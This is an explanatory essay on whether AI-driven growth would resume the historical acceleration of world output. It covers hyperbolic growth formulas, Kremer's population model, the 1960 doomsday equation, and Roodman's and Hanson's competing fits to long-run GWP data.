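# Would AI-driven economic growth resume a historical acceleration or break with history?

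## What is hyperbolic growth, and what is the dispute about AI?

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and forecasters think that artificial intelligence could raise that figure to 30% or more within this century. They point out that growth sped up for thousands of years as the economy became larger, until this acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, and that AI systems able to do research might restart it. Others answer that no large economy has ever sustained growth near 30%, so such a forecast should start with a very low probability. The dispute is therefore about history as well as AI. It concerns whether very fast growth would resume an old pattern or be unprecedented, and how improbable it should seem before anyone examines the AI systems themselves.

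For most of history, more money meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this process stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, and that AI could restart it because money would then buy researchers directly. In this reference, an AI worker is a system that can replace a person in production or research and whose numbers can grow with spending. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concedes that the forecast of explosive growth does in one sense claim "this time is different", since research on AI would have to yield far more than the average research of the past century. He argues that in another sense this time would be the same, because a workforce that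 grew with output was normal until the late nineteenth century. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that growth rose in step with the size of the economy before modern times, so there may be no old pattern to resume.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 each, in 1990 dollars) and at about $74 trillion in 2019. The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long GWP would take to double at its current growth rate. The doubling time is about 70 years at 1% growth and about 23 years at 3%.

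Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. It is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling is faster than the one before. Roodman's two figures are about fifteen and a half doublings apart. If growth had been exponential throughout, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the last one took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

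Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30%, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months and grow about fourteenfold in a decade. The threshold is a convention, and 20% growth would be nearly as unusual.

### The growth formula

One short equation covers both kinds of growth:

g = s · y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate, s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B measures how strongly growth responds to output. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) traces the equation to a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted it to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

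If B is 0, y^B is 1 whatever the size of the economy, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic, while a negative B makes growth slow as the economy expands. With B = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate; with B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, it raises the growth rate by 46%. Some writers reserve "hyperbolic" for B = 1, and Garfinkel states the hypothesis he tests in that form, with the growth rate proportional to output. The wider sense is more useful here because every positive B produces the same two peculiarities.

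When the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a positive power B, each doubling of output takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Output at each point in the doubling from 2y to 4y is twice what it was at the matching point in the doubling from y to 2y, so the growth rate is 2^B times as high and the doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. That is half as long at B = 1 and about 0.68 times as long at B = 0.55.

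The formula also reaches infinity on a definite date. Under the equation, y^(−B) shrinks by the same amount, s·B, every year, so it hits zero after y^(−B)/(s·B) years, which equals 1/(B·g). When y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. At 3% growth and B = 0.55, this happens in about 61 years.

Alexander illustrates B = 1 with an imaginary world of 100 million people. The population takes a thousand years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two other values of B, using the same thousand-year first doubling.

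| Size, as a multiple of the start | Years elapsed, B = 0 | Years elapsed, B = 0.55 | Years elapsed, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,683 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 2,150 | 1,750 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 2,468 | 1,875 |
| 32 | 5,000 | 2,686 | 1,938 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 3,085 | 1,998 |
| Infinite | never | 3,155 | 2,000 |

In the right-hand column, growth starts at 0.05% a year, which gives 1/(1 × 0.0005) = 2,000 years. Someone living in the first few centuries would see almost no growth. The first ten doublings take up all but the last two years, and infinitely many more occur in those two years.

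Actual doublings have been less regular. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The last of these ended in 1975. The next took 20 years and was the first to take longer than the one before it.

Growth rates give another rough check. Because the time left before infinity is 1/(B·g), a tenfold rise in the growth rate cuts that time by nine tenths. With B = 0.55, growth should take about 5,500 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, another 550 to reach 3%, and 55 more to reach 30%. In Roodman's data, as Davidson reports, GWP growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first two steps therefore took some 6,400 and 500 years, close to the predicted times. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Roodman estimated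 B from the same data. The final step, to 30%, should have ended around 1960, but growth has never reached that rate.

### What an infinite forecast refutes

GWP cannot become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail by the date at which it reaches infinity, called its finite-time singularity. The economist Robert Solow saw this as a serious problem with such models. In a line that Roodman quotes, he distinguished between saying that a quantity will eventually pass any bound and saying that it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

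Exponential formulas also fail eventually, though later than hyperbolic ones. Growth of 3% a year for ten thousand years would multiply output by a number with 129 digits, but this doesn't mean the economy did not grow by 3% a year in the recent past. A formula can describe one range of conditions well and fail outside it, usually because something negligible within that range becomes important.

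Roodman suggests two simplifications in the equation that might explain the infinity. First, the equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. He describes a toy economy that moves in steps of one generation, with each unit of output adding one unit to every input, including technology. Output goes from 1 to 4, then to 36, then to 1,764. The growth rate keeps rising, but output is finite at every step. Second, the equation leaves out natural resources. When Roodman let production deplete them in a simulation, output still accelerated for a long time and then collapsed. Either change removes the infinity but keeps the earlier acceleration, so the infinity is no reason to reject the acceleration.

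The impossibility of infinite output is still a reason to be careful about the formula's final years before its singularity, which is when explosive growth would occur. With B = 0.55, the growth rate reaches 30% only about six years before the singularity. That is close enough in time to make the formula look unreliable, but output would still be far from infinite. A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires output to rise by a factor of 10^(1/B), which is 10 at B = 1 and about 66 at B = 0.55. Explosive growth therefore depends on whether the feedback would still work in an economy some tens of times larger than today's. Slow adoption or scarce resources might stop it before that point, but the impossibility of infinite output does not show whether they would.

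*The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, raises a different objection, calling the explosive forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". In the simple growth model it discusses, output depends on accumulated inputs raised to some power. Growth eventually fades if the power is slightly below 1, and output races to infinity if it is slightly above 1. The sign of B matters in the same way. But steady exponential growth requires B to be exactly 0, so the conventional forecast is itself on the knife edge, as both Roodman and Davidson point out. Constant growth is surprisingly hard to derive from theory without assuming it. The think tank is right that the forecasts depend heavily on a number nobody can yet measure for an economy full of AI workers, but this is a reason to be uncertain about B and gives no special support to zero.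 The historical record does support a value near zero, since output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

### Priors and updating

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence about it. Bayesian updating revises that probability by multiplying the odds in favor of the claim by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

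In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the probability of explosive growth by 2100. One starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the other at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Both then learn that AI systems have taken over a large part of industrial research, and both judge this news five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. The first moves to odds of 5 to 99, or about 5%, and the second to 5 to 4, or about 56%. They agree about the evidence, but their estimates still differ more than tenfold because they started so far apart.

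The argument over history matters because a prior usually comes from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate, and the growth record offers more than one. Growth has accelerated a great deal over the past ten thousand years, but there has been no lasting acceleration since 1900. Going by the raw trends alone, Davidson would put some weight on both records, with more on the recent one for forecasts of the near future and increasing weight on the long one for more distant forecasts. That seems sensible, though it leaves the actual weights open. Someone who chooses a low prior because growth has been steady since 1900 has already used that fact and cannot count it again as new evidence.

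### Three baselines

Forecasters disagree about which past pattern to extend, and three candidates recur throughout the debate.

Most economic forecasts extend steady exponential growth. Roodman describes the usual expectation as gross world product (GWP) growing 2.5% a year or less by the end of this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up with richer ones. Growth of 30% a year would be a sharp break from this baseline, so it is natural to start by assigning it a very low probability.

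If the historical norm is a single hyperbolic curve, the formula above with one positive B for the whole record, then the steady growth of recent decades is the anomaly that needs explaining, and explosive growth driven by AI would be a delayed return to the norm. How high a prior this justifies for explosive growth depends on whether the economy ever followed such a curve and, if so, why it left.

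The remaining baseline, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, is a series of growth modes. A growth mode is a long period of roughly exponential growth, such as the farming era, separated from the next by a fast transition. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a model to two million years of estimates. In one version, output doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Using the version he preferred, he calculated that another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to weeks. Garfinkel also thinks in terms of transitions but is more cautious, because the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off event. On this baseline, a large jump has only two or three precedents in human history, and the pattern alone doesn't identify AI as the cause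 of the next one.

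## Why did growth speed up for millennia and then stop speeding up?

In Alexander's account, more food supported more people, more people meant more inventors, and inventors found ways to produce more food, until births fell and the loop ended. This account fits world population well up to the 1960s, but it fits the past 150 years of growth in the richest countries less well. Only some of the rival explanations for those years allow growth to speed up again.

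### More people, more inventors

Before the Industrial Revolution, most people lived close to subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself. If farmers in such a society adopt a better plough, harvests rise, families eat better, more of their children survive, and the population grows. But the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and income per person falls back toward subsistence. The lasting effect of the plough is a larger population that is no richer than before. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after the English economist Thomas Malthus, who made this argument famous. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the argument by comparing countries whose land differed in productivity. In 1500, the more productive places had denser populations but about the same income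 per person as the rest.

The other half of the loop depends on the fact that ideas, unlike food, can be used by any number of people at once. A plough design takes no more work to invent if a million farmers adopt it than if ten do. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

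The economist Michael Kremer put the two halves together. Write A for the level of technology, P for population and c for the inventiveness of an average person. If land accounts for about a third of output, which Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, considers a generous estimate, his basic model comes down to three lines:

income per person = A / P^(1/3)

growth rate of A = c · P

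growth rate of P = 3 · c · P

With land fixed, eight times as many people would each earn half as much, so doubling technology lets the population grow eightfold before income falls back to subsistence. For small steps, 1% better technology supports about 3% more people, which is where the 3 comes from. The population's growth rate ends up proportional to its size. This is the formula g = s · y^B with B = 1 and population in place of output. Total output follows the same path because income per person stays at subsistence.

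The model applies to whole regions in contact with one another, which in modern times means the world, so it does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from all over the world.

Kremer tested it on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. If the pace of technological progress did not depend on population, larger populations would grow no faster than smaller ones. But across 37 dates, he found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as proportionality requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table gives some of his figures. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the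 last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| 1970 | 3,693 | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 0.41 |

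Between the year 1 and 1960, population rose about eighteenfold and its growth rate about thirty-six-fold, so growth was only roughly proportional to population. The table also leaves out periods when population stalled or fell. Kremer's figures show no growth in the 1200s, which he links to the Mongol invasions, a decline in the 1300s with the Black Death, and another standstill between 1600 and 1650. When he used only 11 evenly spaced dates, the slope relating growth to population was twice as steep. The data are better evidence that growth rose with population than of how strongly it did, and the oldest figures are little more than informed guesses.

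A correlation over time might also arise because technology was speeding up by itself and making population grow. Kremer's second test addresses this possibility by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. He found that those with more land, and hence more people to begin with, had faster technological change. An acceleration independent of population would not have favored the larger societies. There are few such cases, but they are the closest historical evidence to an experiment.

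### The doomsday equation

Kremer took his method from three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, set out to challenge the standard biological picture, in which crowding slows a population's growth until its numbers level off. That works for fruit flies in milk bottles. People, they argued, can communicate and form coalitions, until the species resembles a single player in a game against nature. In that case more people might mean a stronger coalition and faster growth. (The argument about inventors, which Scott Alexander's essay attributes to von Foerster, owes more to Kremer and to the economists he drew on.)

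They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out the ones that seemed to copy one another, and fitted a curve by least squares, leaving the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The result was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where "years left" counts down to a date that the fit also supplies, 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the rule is easy to state in words: the population doubles each time half the remaining years have passed. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7%. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his own day to predict the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backward, for fun, and found that the human population would have consisted of one person about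 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

The date was partly a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, from 2021 to 2032. The New York Times reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the center of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth (repeated in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). November 13 was also his birthday. The paper's best-known line, addressed to pessimists, is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." The historian Alan MacEachern learned from von Foerster's papers that in an earlier draft they were going to choke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern (2026) writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he never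 broke character, defending the article in print and then never returning to the subject.

Demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. That objection is sound, but it applies only to the last few years of the curve. Two years later the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability," but it did not. The next table compares the formula with the population figures that Kremer used.

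| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |

For three decades the world had more people than the doomsday equation predicted. MacEachern, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. Alexander says population left the curve in 1961, but that is too early for the total and slightly too early for the growth rate, which peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1968. The formula predicted that growth would keep rising, to 2.7% by 1990. Growth instead averaged 1.8% in the 1980s, and the total fell behind the formula some years after the growth rate did. The formula gave a population of about 37 billion at the start of 2022, the year the actual population reached 8 billion.

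The world had around 8.3 billion people by October 2026, a number the formula gives for 2004 (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The anniversary prompted new commentary on the paper. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in Science, called its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances." The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had missed the irony, and that the paper's point was that a society able to regulate itself will not follow its past curve. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children."

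Cohen is a little unfair. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. It names taxes and legislation as possible means, though its tone suggests little hope of success. The birth rate has since halved, from 32 births per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2 (Hart 2026, *News just in*). The engineers lacked a reason to expect this to happen without anyone designing it. Birchenall's warning also needs care when applied to the older record. The curve rested on some two thousand years of data. The exceptional circumstances came in the mid-twentieth century, when medicine and sanitation had cut death rates but birth rates had not yet fallen. These circumstances pushed population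 above the curve before it dropped below.

### Why richer people had fewer children

As societies became richer, people came to have fewer children instead of more, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer lists several explanations from earlier economists, including the spread of education, changes in how generations support each other, and higher wages, which raise the income parents give up to spend time on children, especially where women's wages rise relative to men's. He does not choose among these explanations. His argument depends only on their combined effect, that population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls with income once they are rich enough.

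In the basic model, people multiply instantly whenever income exceeds subsistence. In Kremer's fuller version, families respond to higher income at a limited rate, and the loop eventually ends through its own effects. For the population to grow faster, incomes must first be somewhat higher. As technology speeds up, population has to grow ever faster to absorb the gains, which takes ever higher incomes. Income per person therefore rises gradually until it reaches the level at which further increases lead to fewer births. Population growth then starts to fall because of higher income, without famine or crowding, and more of each improvement in technology goes into income per person.

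Alexander's essay gives a blunter version, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Humans can reproduce only so fast, and technology eventually began to advance faster than that. Christiano suggests this happened in England and Holland around 1650. Alexander attributes northern Europeans' relative prosperity over the previous three centuries to repeated plagues, which left more land for each survivor. When England's population recovered between 1450 and 1550, incomes fell again, as Malthus would have expected. After about 1650, population and incomes could grow together.

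It is hard to accept that population was growing at its biological limit in 1650. World population grew by about 0.2% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century and ten times as fast in the 1960s. High mortality did lower the limit in 1650, but northern Europeans also married late and had fewer children than they could have. Kremer's argument reaches the same result by assuming only that population grew more slowly than technology required. On that assumption, 1650 is a reasonable guess for two countries, but not for the world as a whole, where population growth kept rising for another three centuries.

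Once births no longer rose with output, much of the growth had to come from machines instead. In Alexander's account, industry tried to make up for the missing people by letting each worker do more. A tractor replaces many farmhands, but farmhands and their children had also been the supply of inventors, and "tractors can't invent things." An economy could now turn money into machines quickly, but this added no potential inventors. The remaining way to turn money into research was to send more people to college, which was slower.

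Economic output has continued to fund research. It pays for microscopes and computers that make inventors more productive, and richer societies have trained a larger fraction of their people as scientists and engineers. But rising output no longer enlarges the population that researchers come from, so the fraction of people in research has had to rise instead, which cannot continue indefinitely.

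### A hundred and fifty years of steady growth

When acceleration ended depends on what one measures. World population growth peaked in 1968, and the doubling time of world output stopped shrinking at about the same time. Acceleration ended much earlier in the richest countries. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% a year to 2% over the nineteenth century. In the United States, it has stayed close to 2%, which doubles incomes every 35 years and multiplies them about twentyfold in 150. Much of the later acceleration worldwide came from falling death rates and from other countries catching up.

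The demographic transition alone does not explain this steadiness. In Kremer's basic model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, whatever causes that number to change. World population quadrupled between 1875 and 1990, so if technology was improving by 2% a year in 1875, it should have been improving by 8% a year by 1990. Falling birth rates would have softened the acceleration but should not have stopped it.

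The leading candidate is that ideas have become harder to find. Alexander mentions it in a parenthesis, saying that researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first while more and more people go into research. The economist Charles Jones gave the thought a precise form, which Kremer adopts. Let d measure how quickly discovery gets harder:

growth rate of A = c · P / A^d

At d = 0 this is the basic model. At d = 1, each doubling of technology halves the rate of technological growth that a given number of people produce, so keeping that rate constant requires twice as many people.

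The effect of d depends on whether population still rises with output. In a Malthusian economy, every advance in technology enlarges the population, and the additional inventors can more than make up for the additional difficulty. If land's share is a third, the growth rate is proportional to P^(1 − d/3). At d = 1 that is P^(2/3), so growth still accelerates, but less sharply. The acceleration would disappear only if d reached 3, meaning that each doubling of technology made discovery eight times as hard. If population instead grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output, technology growth settles at a constant rate equal to population growth divided by d.

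One equation can therefore produce both thousands of years of acceleration and a long stretch of steady growth, without any change in the nature of discovery. Kremer fits both periods by setting d to 0.6 and assuming that total research rises slightly faster than population (as its 1.2 power) because inventors learn from one another. With these values, the old loop gives growth proportional to population, while a modern population growing at 1% a year gives technological progress of 2%. Because Kremer had two free numbers and two facts to match, a good fit was guaranteed, and it proves only that the two periods are compatible. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, pursues the same goal with a growth model in which living standards hardly change for thousands of years and then take off.

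If this explanation is right, acceleration stopped because rising output no longer increased the number of inventors, and it would resume if output did so again. Without such a change, technological progress would depend on population growth and fade along with it. Hart cites estimates that world population will peak at 10.3 billion toward the end of this century.

The rising share of researchers makes the outlook less favorable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the research workforce grew by 4% a year while technology improved by 2%. Then d would be about 2 instead of 0.6, and steady growth would have depended on moving an ever larger share of the population into research, which cannot continue indefinitely. A restored loop would also be weaker than the old record suggests. At d = 2, and with research simply proportional to the number of researchers, the Malthusian growth rate rises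 only with the cube root of population. How hard ideas have become to find therefore affects both the explanation of the past century and the prediction of how strongly growth would respond to a new supply of researchers.

Kremer mentions other possibilities in a footnote. Temporary factors may have held growth down after the Second World War, in which case acceleration might resume without AI. That was easier to believe in 1993 than it is now, three decades later. Economists may also be measuring technological change badly and missing some acceleration, but the error would have to be large to hide a fourfold rise in the growth rate. The last possibility is the most difficult for anyone who expects AI to restart the loop. Invention may no longer be the main constraint on growth. If growth now depends chiefly on things that only one user can have at a time, such as land or skilled workers'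 time, then new ideas would raise output much less than they once did. More researchers would not restore the acceleration unless their discoveries also relaxed those other limits.

A final possible explanation is that each invention made the next one easier, regardless of how many people there were. A shortage of researchers would then have nothing to do with why the acceleration ended or whether it returns. Kremer calculates that, to match the population record, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. He estimates that technology did double in the postwar decades, but growth did not rise. The explanation works only if this effect stopped at just the right moment, which Kremer finds implausible because modern research builds on earlier science more systematically than the tinkering of past centuries did.

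## Did past growth follow one curve or a few jumps?

Kremer tested his theory on population because he had no estimates of world output over the same span. Later authors had such estimates but disagreed about the shape of growth. David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve, with the Industrial Revolution as one steep part of it. Robin Hanson fitted a series of jumps, with the growth rate staying the same for thousands of years before jumping. Ben Garfinkel argues that the ancient figures are too poor to choose between these shapes, though he leans toward a jump.

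### A curve with random shocks

Roodman used 36 estimates of gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The population figures up to 1400 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's estimates begin in the year 1, so for 10,000 BCE Roodman assumed Maddison's subsistence income of $400 a person. He filled the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. The early GWP estimates therefore mostly track population. McEvedy and Jones conceded that their early population figures were hypothetical, though they said they had seldom made numbers up.

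Roodman's model adds two terms to the growth formula g = s · y^B: a small constant rate of decay and a random shock at every moment. A shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also lowers its growth rate and so delays later growth. Roodman adapted the mathematics from the pricing of stock options, which also depends on how random movements build up. He then searched for the values of s, B, the decay rate and the shock size that made the actual history most probable. His best estimate of B was 0.55, with a 95% range of roughly 0.46 to 0.65, and a statistical test firmly rejected constant exponential growth.

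With these values fixed, Roodman could simulate alternative histories. Starting from the economy of 10,000 BCE, the median simulation reached infinity in 1527, but in a sample of twenty, one economy did so by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated values. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never getting there is about 1 in 10^69. Both the 16-year margin and this probability assume that the model is correct. The margin reflects only how precisely the data determine the median, and the possibility that the model is wrong matters far more.

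The estimates also vary with the data, as these alternative fits show.

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with the earliest outputs cut by nearly two thirds | 0.49 | 2050 |
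| Preferred, with the earliest outputs multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World population instead of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 |

B is well above zero in every row, and even large errors in the oldest figures change little if they all run in the same direction. The date is more sensitive to the choice of data, and using yearly data after 1950 delays it by 26 years. Roodman suspects that the yearly data bias B downward, because output tends to return to its trend after a recession and his model has no such tendency, but he only mildly prefers the ten-yearly data. The estimate of B also depends on the statistical method. Kremer's regression, on much the same population figures, put it at about 1.

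Another weakness of the model is that, when Roodman fitted it to yearly data and the full million years, it implied only a 2% chance that the human economy of a million years ago would ever take off. Perhaps our ancestors were lucky. Roodman also suggests that one set of parameter values may not fit the periods both before and after language evolved.

### The dates that do not fit

A curve can fit well on average and still miss systematically, so Roodman tested the model at 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, Roodman refitted the model to the earlier data alone, simulated output up to that date, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among the simulated values. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

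Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the range Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the fast growth of earlier decades. If the model were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of three such values in a row anywhere among the 14 dates. Output at all four dates since 1990 fell in the low percentiles. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

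The curve also implies a growth rate for 2019 that anyone can check. The time left before infinity is 1/(B · g), so a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 must have a growth rate in 2019 of

g = 1/(0.55 × 28) = 0.065, or 6.5% a year.

In Roodman's data, output grew by 2.9% that year. Growth on the curve is proportional to y^0.55, so the 6.5% rate also determines the curve's growth rate at every earlier level of output. The next table compares those rates with the growth that followed.

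| Period | Growth on the curve at the start (% a year) | Actual average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

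The economy was mostly behind the curve until 1700, then ahead of it for almost three centuries, at times by a factor of three, and has since fallen behind again. The curve fits well overall partly because these errors cancel. The forecast date of 2047 also moves later as long as growth stays ordinary. After seven more years of 3% growth, the same curve would reach infinity about 25 years after 2026, in 2051.

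One slow year is weak evidence against Roodman's model, because the model's shocks are so large. At 2019 output, its fitted values imply a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in yearly growth. Actual growth has varied much less, staying between −0.7% and 5.8% since 1990. The model also treats successive shocks as independent. One reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* objects that a slow doubling makes another slow doubling more likely, so the true range of possible dates must be wider than the model's.

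### Hanson's staircase

Hanson first modeled past growth as a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own fixed rate. The slowest starts out largest and dominates for a long time, while the faster ones start out tiny and eventually overtake it. The sum needed four terms to fit well. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

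Hanson preferred a version with three terms, in which the speed of each transition can vary. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. When a is large, total output is close to the larger term, so the economy switches abruptly from the old growth rate to the new one. When a is near 0, the total grows at a weighted average of the two rates, and the weight shifts slowly toward the new mode. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, while farming and industry made each other more productive.

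| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Dominant from | Doubling time, preferred version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the preferred version of Hanson's model, industry would double output every 6.3 years if it made up the whole economy, but it does not become the larger term until 2020. The model predicts growth of about 5.5% a year at that point, halfway between the two modes' rates, and rising toward 11%. It therefore overstates recent growth almost as much as Roodman's curve does. Paul Christiano similarly notes in his comments on Garfinkel's post that the recent stagnation is surprising on Hanson's model too.

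Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponentials because four of them have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. Hanson also fitted output directly to the date, so if a plague reduced output, a hyperbola would count as wrong at every later date, even if growth afterwards followed its formula exactly. Roodman's method avoids this by predicting each observation from the one before. He also objects that authors in this literature, including Hanson, rarely specify how the random errors behave, and that without this there is no rigorous way to say one model fits better than another.

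Roodman also criticizes the theory and the oldest data. Taken literally, the sum of exponentials means that the process behind modern industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, on a scale too small to notice. It also describes output as a function of time, without explaining how the state of the economy at one moment produces the next. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can begin, but his fitted equations do not include this mechanism.

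The evidence for steady growth in the hunting era is thin. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced the older population estimates with two newer ones: 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million about 750,000 years ago. Roodman points out that the first estimate comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and that other people may have been alive at the time. He also checked the calculation behind the second. Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate, multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometers by 0.28 people per square kilometer, which gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Half a million is close to an exponential curve that doubles every 230,000 years, but ten million would be more than twenty times too high to fit it.

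### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. In his preferred version, he treats the evolution of animal brains, with brain size doubling every 34 million years, as a mode before hunting. That gives him three earlier transitions to compare, which imply a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. If such a mode became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

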